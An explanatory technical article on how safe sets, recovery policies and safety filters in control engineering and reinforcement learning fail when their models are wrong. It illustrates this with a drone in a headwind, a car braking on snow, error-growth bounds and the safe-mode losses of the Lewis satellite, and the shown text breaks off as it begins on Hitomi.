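# When the Model Is Wrong: How Pre-Defined Safe States and Recovery Policies Become Invalid

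## Safe sets, safe states and recovery policies

Most machines that can hurt someone have a plan, prepared by their designers, for when something goes wrong. A lift cuts its motor and clamps its brakes. A spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions from the ground. Such a plan includes a judgement about which conditions are safe, a resting condition to retreat to, and a procedure for getting there. Designers derive all three from a model, a description of how the machine and its surroundings behave, because they cannot try out every situation beforehand. If the model stops matching the machine or its surroundings, the plan can stop working too, sometimes without any outward sign. Two fields that study such plans closely are control engineering, which designs the rules that steer physical machines, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act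 by trial and error from a reward signal.

### A drone that has to come home

Suppose a camera drone flies out over a valley and has to come back. Its *state* is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. A real drone's state would include height, speed and tilt, but this example uses only the distance d to the launch pad in metres and the charge b left in the battery in per cent. The *transition model* is the rule that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. If the drone covers 600 metres a minute and uses 5 per cent of a full battery doing so, one minute of flying home takes it from (d, b) to (d − 600, b − 5). Control engineers call such a rule the dynamics model. In reinforcement learning it is usually a probability, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues,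 2023) defines it this way.

The *constraint set* contains the states in which no harm is occurring now, even if harm will follow. For the drone, these are the states in which the battery still has charge. Three kilometres out with 20 per cent left, the drone is flying normally and is inside the constraint set. But the flight home takes five minutes and 25 per cent of the battery, so if the pad is the only place to land, the pilot can no longer save the drone.

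*Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this difference between being harmless now and being safe the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. When they are slightly more than 30 metres apart, they break no rule, but the second aircraft may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

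Engineers therefore work with a smaller set, called the *safe set*. It contains the states from which, according to the model, some available policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) keeps the system inside the constraint set from then on. For the drone, it is the set of states with b ≥ d/120. Each minute of flying home uses 5 points of charge and shortens the distance by 600 metres, which reduces the charge needed for the rest of the trip by the same 5 points. The margin b − d/120 therefore stays constant, and a drone that turns round with a margin of zero or more reaches the pad. A set that the system never leaves once it is inside is called *invariant*. Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance depends on both the machine and its controller, so the same drone with a less efficient way of flying home would have a smaller safe set.

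The pad is the drone's *safe state*, a resting condition chosen in advance as the place to retreat to. Standing still is the obvious choice where it is possible. In automated driving, a stable stop of this kind is called the minimal risk condition. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may choose a circle it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft may have a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that many such resting conditions are infinitely thin, so the slightest push takes the system out of them. They recommend a controller that pulls the system back.

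The *recovery policy*, also called a backup policy or a fallback, is the prepared rule for getting to the safe state, here "fly straight home and land". The *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed action against the safe set and replaces the unsafe ones. Designers can work out the safe set beforehand as a formula, like b ≥ d/120, or the filter can simulate the recovery policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If it simulates, it lets the action pass only if the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in the safe state. Both methods rely on the transition model. Formulas become intractable for complicated machines. Simulation copes better when circumstances change, because engineers only have to update its parameters, but Hobbs and colleagues note that its forecasts grow less accurate as the path gets longer. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026)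 gives a single description of this sort for three current designs: backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper.

Fighter aircraft have flown with such a filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. On the F-16, its entire recovery policy is to roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash and carried out the manoeuvre less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

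### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The use of a trusted controller as a backup for a more capable one goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, whose inventors were worried about software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) reports that factories and armed forces kept outdated computers running because one faulty update could halt a plant. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority, which gives no defence against a design error that every copy shares. It also makes upgrading awkward, because a new version has no effect when installed on a minority of the machines, and if it has a bug, installing it on the majority brings the system down.

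Sha and colleagues let the controllers differ and judged them by their effect on the plant. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishaps (states that involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. A "safety unit" could take control away from the newer software. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep balanced upright, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the program while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than it was under the old controller.

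The idea got its slogan from the title of a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified routine stops it from altering the items, checks that its output is in order, and falls back on the slow program when the answer is late or wrong. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller,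 the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Anyone can check whether a list is in order by looking at it, but an aircraft's steering command can't be checked by inspection, as Sha concedes. Simplex instead predicts the state that the command would produce and checks whether the simple controller could still handle it. This check is only as reliable as the model used for the prediction.

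Simplex is still in use. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the complex part is a deep neural network. A monitor checks the system's state, the network's behaviour, or both, and switches to a simpler controller when danger is near.

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this arrangement and called it *shielding*. A learning program has to try out actions, some of which could wreck a real robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield is placed either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, point to the same benefit that Sha sought: engineers have to verify only the backup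 policy, which can be simple, and can treat the learned policy as a black box.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to build a shield for a learner that moves over a slippery grid towards a goal, with lava nearby. A program takes a model of the grid and a safety property (never end up in the lava), computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks the actions that are too risky for a chosen threshold, either 0.01 or 0.001. The threshold determines how far the learner has to stay from the lava. All the risk figures come from the model, which includes how slippery the grid is.

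### If the model holds

Proofs about safety filters differ a great deal in their mathematics and very little in their logical form:

If the system starts in the safe set, and at every step it actually moves in a way the model allows for, it stays in the safe set.

Let S be the safe set and C the constraint set. The next state is F(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the action the filter lets through, and w is an error term for all the model's small errors. Let W be the range of errors the designers allowed for; its size is the *disturbance bound*. The guarantee is that if the initial state x₀ is in S and every w that occurs is in W, then every later state is in S, and therefore in C.

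Goodall and Belardinelli prove a probabilistic version. They assume that every run starts in a certain invariant set, that the backup policy keeps the system inside it, and that the set lies within the constraints. At each step their shield allows a small risk that the backup policy could not bring the system back, and the total risk is at most the sum of these risks. To keep the total within 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the shield can allow a risk of one in 100,000 at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli learn the transition model from data instead of requiring, as is usual, that it be fully known, but they still assume that the limit on disturbances and the amount of sensor noise are known. A survey of the field by Zhao and colleagues lists each method's assumptions alongside its guarantees. The assumptions include fully known dynamics, a simulator that stands in for the real system, and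 perfectly learned dynamics.

An accident shows that one of the assumptions of such a theorem was false, not that the theorem is wrong. In that case, the theorem implies nothing about the outcome, good or bad. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid where the real system deviates significantly from it.

The drone is three kilometres out with 30 per cent of its charge left. The requirement at that distance is 25 per cent, so the filter would let it fly a little further. Then a headwind of 4 metres a second cuts its ground speed from 600 to 360 metres a minute, and the pilot turns for home at once. Each minute of flight lowers the required charge by 3 percentage points but uses 5, so the margin shrinks by 2 points a minute and reaches zero after two and a half minutes. The filter raises the alarm at that point, but the recovery policy is already running and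 there is nothing else to switch to. The battery runs out after six minutes, with the drone still 840 metres short of the pad.

The designers could have allowed for the wind. With a disturbance bound of 4 metres a second, the safe set becomes b ≥ d/72, and a drone that turned back in time would have got home. But at half charge the drone may then go only 3.6 kilometres out instead of 6, even on calm days. Wide bounds reduce performance, and they can also reduce safety if people lose patience with the filter. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers measured when pilots felt that a recovery had become urgent. They concluded that pilots would consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance unless it came in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to recover, which leaves little room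 for error in the model.

### Three ways for the plan to fail

A wrong model can spoil the plan at three different points, which call for different repairs.

If the safe set is too large, it contains states from which the system can no longer recover, and the filter starts the recovery too late. This happened to the drone in the headwind. Flying straight home was the right policy, and it would have worked with 45 per cent left in the battery.

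The recovery policy can fail to reach the safe state. Suppose the drone's policy is to fly home in a straight line at a height of 50 metres, but a builder has since put up a 70-metre crane on that line. Turning back earlier or having a fuller battery would not help. The drone could get home by flying round the crane, but the policy keeps it on the straight line.

The safe state may also stop being safe. Suppose a pilot launches the drone from a boat, the drone stores the deck's coordinates as its home, and the boat drifts away. The drone later returns to those coordinates and lands in the sea, even though the filter and the recovery policy both work correctly.

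A rough test for telling these failures apart is to ask whether starting the recovery earlier would have saved the system. If so, the safe set was too large. If not, the recovery policy was at fault if the system never reached the state its designers intended, and the choice of safe state was at fault if it did. However, where a filter defines its safe set by simulating the recovery policy, a policy that has stopped working also makes that set too large, and some accidents involve more than one of these failures.

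### Where models go wrong

*Model misspecification* is the general name for a difference between the model behind a safety argument and the real system. It has several sources.

- A parameter has the wrong value. The drone's battery has aged, and a minute of flight takes 7 per cent of it where the model has 5.
- An effect is missing altogether. The drone's model had no term for wind. Hobbs and colleagues observe that models without an error term leave out external disturbances, which every real system meets.
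- The estimate of the present state is wrong. With a failed navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers blocked the manoeuvre whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. Sha and colleagues simply assumed in 1995 that the controller can observe the state of the plant.
- The surroundings have changed, as with the crane and the boat. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data, and a mast that went up after the survey would not be in them.
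- People use the system outside the conditions its designers had in mind. The usual model of the inverted pendulum treats the sine of the tilt angle as equal to the angle, which is nearly true up to about 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and increasingly false beyond. For Auto GCAS the designers listed conditions in which the manoeuvre must not start, among them landing and aerial refuelling.

Any of these sources can lead to any of the three failures, and a remedy for one source often assumes that another is absent. Sha later worked on the weakness in Simplex. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out that the original design relies on a given model of the physical system, so damage can make its safe set invalid. If the wheels of the pendulum's cart are damaged, for example, friction rises and the old calculations no longer apply. Their version adds a *runtime monitor*, which estimates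 during operation how far the real motion departs from the model. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, control passes to a more robust backup controller. The proof still requires known limits on how much the damage can change the motion, a minimum time between failures, and sensors and actuators that never fail.

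## A car braking on a road more slippery than its model assumes

The drone turned back too late because its designers had calculated the safe set for still air. A car can fail the same way on a slippery road, and the arithmetic is short enough to work through in full.

A tyre can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the weight resting on it. The friction coefficient μ is about 0.8 on a dry road and about 0.3 on packed snow. The brakes can therefore slow a car at a rate of at most μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car that brakes this hard from speed v travels v²/(2μg) before stopping. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25.5 metres for μ = 0.8 and 68 metres for μ = 0.3. The formula leaves out the road's slope and the time the driver and brakes take to respond.

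Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. The car's state consists of its speed and the gap to the lorry, and the constraint set contains the states in which the gap is above zero. The recovery policy is to brake as hard as the tyres allow, and the safe state is a standstill behind the lorry. If the designers assumed a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, a car doing 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres is inside their safe set, because they expect it to stop with 14.5 metres to spare. On snow, 40 metres of full braking lowers v² only from 400 to 165, so the car hits the lorry at about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h).

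### A barrier function for braking

A *control barrier function* turns a safe set into a rule that a computer can apply many times a second. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car,

h = gap − v²/(2μg),

which is the distance that would remain in front of the car if it braked fully from now on. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a general recipe for such functions: choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as a swerve or rapid braking, work out where it leads from each state, and let h be the smallest margin along the way. With full braking as the manoeuvre and the gap as the margin, the recipe yields the formula above.

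The system stays in the set if h never falls at the moments when it is zero, a result that goes back to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. A filter that used only this fact would do nothing until the last moment and then slam on the brakes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, whose worked examples include adaptive cruise control, use a condition that applies throughout the set:

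ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h shrink quickly while the margin is large, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at zero. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to what the driver or the planning software proposed.

For the car, let a be the acceleration, which is negative during braking. The gap closes at speed v, while braking shortens the distance needed to stop, so ḣ = −v − va/(μg). Under full braking a equals −μg, the two terms cancel, and h stays constant. Taking α(h) = 2h for this example, the condition becomes

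a ≤ μg(2h/v − 1).

The car may hold its speed (a = 0) as long as h is at least v/2, which is 10 metres at 20 m/s.

The car now approaches the lorry on snow from 100 metres away. With the right value, μ = 0.3, the filter would start braking at a gap of 78 metres and the car would stop in time. With μ = 0.8, the filter lets the car hold 20 m/s until the gap is 35.5 metres. At 68 metres, the car passes the last point from which full braking could prevent a collision, but the filter computes a margin of 42.5 metres there and approves the proposal to keep going. Braking starts about 1.6 seconds later, and gently, because the condition still permits h to shrink. By the time the filter requires more braking than snow can provide, the gap is about 31 metres. The car hits the lorry at roughly 14 m/s.

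The filter's calculation is correct except for the value of μ. As with the drone, the safe set was too large. The same braking would have worked if it had begun at 78 metres.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a filter of this kind on an automated heavy truck that had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The filter worked in simulation. In the experiment, the real brakes responded differently from the simplified model, and the truck violated the safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The team then measured the discrepancy and added a term to allow for it. With this term, the truck braked earlier and harder and kept its distance.

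In their analysis, a model error enlarges the set in which the system stays, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) had already given conditions under which the guarantee weakens gradually in this way. This is useful when the error is small. By the braking formula, if the true μ is 0.75 instead of 0.8, a car that starts full braking at h = 0 and 20 m/s overshoots by 1.7 metres, which a small buffer would absorb. If the true μ is 0.3, as on snow, the car overshoots by 42.5 metres, which is far too much for gradual weakening to help.

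### The price of assuming the worst

The obvious remedy is to calculate the car's maximum speed from the lowest friction it might meet. If the car must be able to stop within its sensor range, say 50 metres, that speed is √(2μg × 50) metres per second, where μ is the lowest friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration.

| Friction μ | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest speed with 50 m of sight |
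|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25.5 m | 28 m/s |
| 0.3 | 68 m | 17 m/s |
| 0.1 | 204 m | 10 m/s |

Designers who allow for snow all year round cut the permitted speed from 28 to 17 m/s, so a trip at the limit takes 63 per cent longer, even on dry days. The car is still not safe on ice, where μ can be near 0.1. Allowing for ice would cut the limit to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

A worst-case filter can be so cautious that the machine no longer does its job. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, simulated a small drone that had to descend past five pairs of obstacles while the wind reversed without warning and an unknown load added 30 per cent to its mass. One of the filters they compared assumed the worst wind and drag within fixed bounds. It kept the drone safe in all 26 runs, which would be a perfect score if only safety were measured, but the drone never reached the goal because the filter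 made it climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and stay away. This filter could adjust only the total thrust, so the result may exaggerate how badly worst-case filters perform in general.

A low value of μ also fails to describe a road that is icy under the left wheels and dry under the right. If each wheel brakes as hard as it can, the stronger grip on one side turns the car, and it may spin. If both sides brake equally, the car stays straight but takes longer to stop. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) presents a controller that shortens the stopping distance by allowing limited sideways motion. It worked in simulation, provided that the driver's steering changed slowly. The controller uses friction to calculate the maximum available brake force, so someone still has to supply the friction value. On such a road, "brake as hard as the tyres allow" can be the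 wrong recovery policy even if the car starts braking in time.

### Learning the friction while driving

A car that could measure μ as it went would avoid both the crash and the permanent slow driving, but ordinary driving provides little information about μ. Braking at 2 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.2. If the car slows as expected, its computer can infer only that μ is at least 0.2, which is true on both snow and dry asphalt.

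Tyres give a faint additional clue to the friction. A braking wheel turns slightly more slowly than the car's speed implies, and engineers call the relative difference *slip*. As slip increases, the tyre's force rises almost in a straight line, then levels off to a peak and falls as the tyre slides. The peak determines μ, but everyday driving stays on the straight part, so some methods try to infer the peak from the slope of that part. Ojala (2026) reports in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that the measured slope tends to be noisy and, on some surfaces, does not correlate with friction at all.

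Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, tested how much slip the data must cover to recover a tyre's curve. They generated noisy data from a known curve and fitted a standard four-parameter formula to it. With data up to 2 per cent slip, the fitted curve rose far above the true peak. This error is dangerous for a safety filter, which would assume more grip than the road provides. With data up to 8 per cent, which included the peak, the fit was good up to that point but wrong for a fully sliding tyre. Only data up to 75 per cent slip gave the whole curve. Even recordings from an autonomous racing car left some of the parameters uncertain.

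In Ojala's own experiment, a simulated saloon car drove over patches of different friction, accelerating, braking and steering sharply enough that the tyres often reached their limits. Standard estimators that run during the drive had average errors in μ of 0.26 to 0.29. Versions that ignored uninformative moments had errors of 0.10 to 0.14, and a new method that processes the whole recording afterwards had an error of 0.05. Ojala expects worse results in natural driving, which seldom takes tyres to their limits. An error of 0.1 is already serious on snow. If μ is 0.3 but the car's model assumes 0.4, the predicted stopping distance from 20 m/s is 51 metres and the actual distance is 68. The new method produces its estimate too late to help the car that made the recording, but connected cars could pass the result to those behind.

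Alternatively, the car can test the road on purpose. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a system that applies extra torque to the wheels to learn the peak friction while still following the driver's input. It does this only when the test would improve the estimate, but the test uses some of the grip that the car may need for steering. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, try to do without an accurate value of μ. Their filter compares the response of the car's body with a simple model's prediction, and it limits the average risk in the worst cases. This too works only if the response reveals the low grip early enough, and a car cruising on snow at constant speed towards a lorry behaves much as it would on a dry road.

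### When the corrected safe set excludes the car

Suppose the estimate does arrive, but only when the car is 40 metres from the lorry. The computer replaces 0.8 with 0.3, and h drops from 14.5 to −28 metres although the car has hardly moved. The car's current state is outside the corrected safe set.

With the corrected numbers, the condition requires a deceleration of about 11 m/s² at 20 m/s, but the tyres can deliver only 2.9 m/s². Engineers call such a problem *infeasible* because no available action satisfies the constraint. Ames and colleagues point out in their 2019 overview that if noise or a modelling error has pushed a system out of the safe set, actions that satisfy the control barrier function's condition bring it back. The car has no such action, because full braking would only keep the margin h constant at −28 metres until the car reached the lorry.

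This problem is hard to avoid for a car that learns from its own braking. In the approach from 100 metres, the tyres first reach their grip limit at a gap of about 31 metres, when the filter commands more force than the snow can supply. That is the first clear evidence of the true μ, and it comes 37 metres too late to prevent the crash. A better estimator would not help much, because the car has hardly any data on grip before it brakes hard. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as a brake test further back or a car that passed earlier.

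Engineers therefore need to design the software's response to an infeasible state separately. The drone simulations by AL-Sunni and colleagues included three filters that keep re-estimating the forces on the drone. In 21 of the 78 runs with these filters, the drone collided with an obstacle. Before each collision, the filter had found no admissible action near an obstacle, and the program had then passed on the unfiltered command. That command came from a controller that flew straight for the goal and ignored obstacles.

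van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, choose a better default. If their filter finds no solution, it hands over to the recovery policy until a solution exists again. They prove that this keeps the system safe, as long as the disturbances stay within the bound that the designers assumed. The car on snow has broken that bound, so the proof does not cover it. Braking fully is still worthwhile, because an impact at 12.8 m/s carries 41 per cent of the energy of one at 20. Steering into an empty lane might be better still. But a safe set divides states only into safe and unsafe, and the designers have to decide separately which of several unsafe outcomes is least bad.

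### How errors grow during a recovery

Unlike the model in the braking example, which has one badly wrong number, many models are slightly wrong everywhere. When a filter uses such a model to simulate its recovery policy, the small errors accumulate over the manoeuvre.

To put a limit on this, suppose that the real system's rate of change never differs from the model's by more than ε. The growth also depends on how strongly the system magnifies small differences. Its *Lipschitz constant* L measures this: under the recovery policy, two states a distance r apart move at rates that differ by at most L × r. Let δ be the distance between the real state and the predicted one. It starts at zero. At each moment the model error adds at most ε to its growth rate, and the distance that already exists adds at most Lδ, so

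δ′ ≤ ε + Lδ.

The largest δ that this allows after a time T is

δ(T) = (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

For ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is 1.9 after 3 seconds and 14.7 after 5 seconds. Without the magnification, the errors would add up to 0.3 and 0.5.

van Wijk and colleagues build their filter on this bound. Around each predicted recovery path they draw a tube that widens according to the formula, and the filter accepts a state only if the whole tube stays within the constraints and ends in a region where the recovery policy can hold the system. A longer recovery time at first makes the set of accepted states larger, because the system can return from further away. Beyond a certain length the tube becomes so wide at its end that the set shrinks again. Designers therefore cannot make up for a poor model by giving the recovery more time.

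For models that predict probabilities instead of a single path, the usual measure of error is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any one event. Suppose a model certifies that a 50-step recovery succeeds with probability 0.99, and the total variation between its prediction and reality is 0.01 at every step. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the standard fact that a real run can be paired with a modelled one so that the two diverge with a probability of only 0.01 at each step. The chance that they still match after 50 steps is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. In the worst case, every real run that diverges fails while its modelled counterpart succeeds, so the true chance of recovery may be as low as 0.99 − 0.395, or about 0.6.

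Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the multiplying form of this bound. Older proofs added up the errors, which would give 0.49 here and no useful bound after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr also show with a two-state example that their bound cannot be improved in general. In one version, the system always stays in the good state, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. If that chance is 0.01, the system is still in the good state after 50 steps with probability 0.605.

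An error of 0.01 per step is also hard to rule out by testing. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 independent trials are enough to estimate the probability of a single event to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. To lose no more than one percentage point over the 50 steps, the designers would need an error of about 0.0002 per step, which raises the number of trials given by the same inequality to about 46 million.

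Both bounds assume the worst case, in which the error pushes in the most harmful direction at every step and nothing pulls the system back. The braking car's deviation is smaller than the first bound. When the modelled car (μ = 0.8) has stopped, a real one on an open snowy road is 16 metres further on and still doing 12.5 m/s. Combining these differences gives a distance of about 20 between the two states, while the formula, with L = 1, would allow 58.

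A recovery policy that keeps correcting the system's course can do much better. In a spacecraft example by van Wijk and colleagues, the backup controller damps the craft's rotation, so two different rotations become more alike over time. If differences decay at rate k, the bound becomes (ε/k)(1 − e^(−kT)). For ε = 0.1 and k = 1, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the recovery lasts. In the probabilistic case, if the policy corrects nine out of ten runs that stray from the predicted path, the chance of a fatal departure falls to 0.001 per step, and the recovery succeeds with probability about 0.94.

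This kind of correction works only if the controller can apply more force than it is already applying. The spacecraft's controller can apply more torque when the craft turns faster than predicted, but a car already braking at the limit of its tyres can't brake harder when it slows less than predicted.

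## Spacecraft lost through their own safe modes

Most uncrewed spacecraft have a self-correcting recovery policy of this kind, called *safe mode* or safe hold. On-board software starts it after detecting a failed part, a reading far outside the normal range or, in some designs, a long silence from the ground. The software switches off the scientific instruments and other nonessential systems but keeps the radio, temperature control and pointing control running. It stops any tumbling, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for commands. People on the ground then look for the cause and resume the mission, which takes from a few hours to several weeks.

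Spacecraft enter safe mode often and usually recover. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) use a database of 240 entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of more than eleven each. A spacecraft must leave safe mode before it can enter it again, so nearly all of these entries ended in recovery. Under Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), the fault that triggers safe mode should not also be able to defeat it, and the mode should use the least hardware that can hold the spacecraft in a safe orientation.

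NASA's Lewis, Japan's Hitomi and NASA's Lunar Trailblazer all had a safe mode, and in each case it helped to destroy the mission.

### Lewis and its unmeasured axis

The company TRW built Lewis, a small Earth-observation satellite, under NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" policy. Lewis reached a parking orbit at 300 kilometres on 23 August 1997 and was to climb to 523 kilometres within a month. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), TRW's specification required the safe mode to keep the craft facing the Sun and its battery charged for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. The software pointed the craft's x-axis at the Sun and corrected any drift with short thruster firings.

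A single gyroscope unit measured rotation about the y- and z-axes, but not about the x-axis, which pointed at the Sun. The designers believed they did not need the third measurement, because a craft that turns about the line to the Sun keeps its panels in full sunlight. But x was the craft's intermediate axis of inertia, and rotation about that axis is unstable.

A body's *moment of inertia* about an axis measures how hard it is to change its spin about that axis. Every rigid body has three perpendicular principal axes, with moments I₁ < I₂ < I₃ in the general case. A paperback held shut with a rubber band and thrown into the air turns cleanly if it spins about an axis parallel to its long edge (smallest moment) or perpendicular to its covers (largest moment), but flips over if it spins about an axis parallel to its short edge (intermediate moment).

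Euler's equations explain the flip. With ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ as the rates of rotation about the three axes, and no outside force turning the body, they are

I₁ω̇₁ = (I₂ − I₃)ω₂ω₃

I₂ω̇₂ = (I₃ − I₁)ω₃ω₁

I₃ω̇₃ = (I₁ − I₂)ω₁ω₂.

Suppose the body spins about the intermediate axis at a rate Ω, with only a slight wobble about the other two. The product ω₃ω₁ is then tiny, so ω₂ stays at Ω. In the other two equations, the wobble about axis 1 feeds the wobble about axis 3 and the reverse. Combining them gives ω̈₁ = λ²ω₁, where

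λ = Ω√[(I₂ − I₁)(I₃ − I₂)/(I₁I₃)].

Both brackets are positive, so the wobble grows like e^(λt). For a spin about either of the other axes, the expression under the root is negative, and the wobble only swings back and forth.

In an invented example, a spacecraft has moments of inertia of 80, 100 and 120 kg·m² and spins at one revolution a minute. λ is then about 0.021 per second, so the wobble grows tenfold every 108 seconds. A wobble a thousandth as large as the spin would grow to match it in about five and a half minutes. If the spacecraft spun a tenth as fast, this would take nearly an hour, and without any spin the wobble would not grow.

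Unlike a perfectly rigid body, a real spacecraft eventually stops flipping, because it loses energy as its parts flex and its fuel sloshes. Its angular momentum L stays the same. The energy of a spin is L²/(2I), where I is the moment of inertia about the spin axis, so energy is lowest when I is largest. The craft therefore ends up spinning about the axis with the largest moment of inertia, at right angles to the one it started with.

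### From uneven thrusters to an empty battery

On the morning of 25 August, Lewis's only ground crew switched the satellite from its backup computer to its main one. The crew then had no contact with it for about three hours. When contact resumed, Lewis's attitude was uncontrolled, it pointed about 28 degrees away from the Sun, and its battery was 43 per cent discharged. The crew put it into safe mode and watched it for four hours. It stayed stable and its battery fully recharged, so they left for a rest period of about nine hours.

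According to NASA's board, the thrusters probably did not all push equally, so their firings slowly set the craft spinning about the x-axis, which the gyroscope could not measure. As the spin built up, part of it passed into the z-axis, which the gyroscope did measure. The software fired the thrusters to cancel the z-axis rotation, and this took more firing as the craft spun faster.

TRW had limited thruster use to save fuel and to keep a fault from spinning up the spacecraft. The software disabled the thrusters if they fired about any axis for more than 225 milliseconds in 61.4 seconds, or about 0.4 per cent of the time. When the main thrusters exceeded this limit, the software disabled them and handed control to the backup computer, which had its own set. Those thrusters soon exceeded the limit too, and the software disabled them as well.

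Nothing now opposed the instability. The spin moved from the x-axis to the axis of largest inertia, and the craft turned through up to 90 degrees, which left the panels nearly edge-on to the Sun. When the crew returned, Lewis was making about two revolutions a minute and the battery was 72 per cent discharged, rising to 82 per cent by the next pass over a ground station. Each pass lasted about five minutes. The crew re-enabled the backup thrusters and ordered three one-second pulses to slow the spin, but they had addressed the second and third commands wrongly, so the craft carried out only the first. NASA never regained contact, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere on 28 September.

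Lewis reached exactly the attitude its designers intended for safe mode, so starting safe mode earlier would not have saved it. Holding that attitude required constant correction, but the designers had given the controller no way to measure the most important motion.

### What the Lewis simulations left out

TRW tested this safe mode with a simulation adapted from the one for TOMS, an ozone-mapping satellite whose pointing system was the basis for Lewis's. TOMS, however, pointed its axis of largest inertia at the Sun, and spin about that axis is stable. It also had rate measurements for all three axes. The TOMS simulation left out uneven thrust because its engineers had studied that with a separate tool, and the Lewis version left it out too. The Lewis simulation also started the craft with no spin about the x-axis and assumed the thin air at 523 kilometres, although Lewis was still at 300.

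In the simulation, the safe mode remained stable for about twice the required 72 hours. But λ is proportional to the spin rate, and the simulation included neither a spin nor anything likely to start one, so running it for a month would probably have shown nothing new. TRW then ran a 100-minute ground test that included spacecraft hardware but relied on the same assumptions about the orbit and the thrusters.

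After the loss, engineers added uneven thrusters to the simulation, and the simulated craft spun up about the intermediate axis and went out of control much as Lewis had in orbit. The board also found that engineers on a commercial spacecraft of very similar design had discovered the instability in their own analysis during the same period and had made its safe mode use more than one gyroscope. Lewis's designers had decided against this because they thought a failed gyroscope would then endanger the safe mode. Their reason resembles Goddard's advice to use as little hardware as possible, but that advice applies only to hardware beyond what a safe attitude requires.

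### Hitomi's phantom rotation

Japan spent 31 billion yen (about $280 million) on Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. It launched on 17 February 2016 and broke apart on 26 March. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, traces the loss to an error in the craft's estimate of its own rotation.

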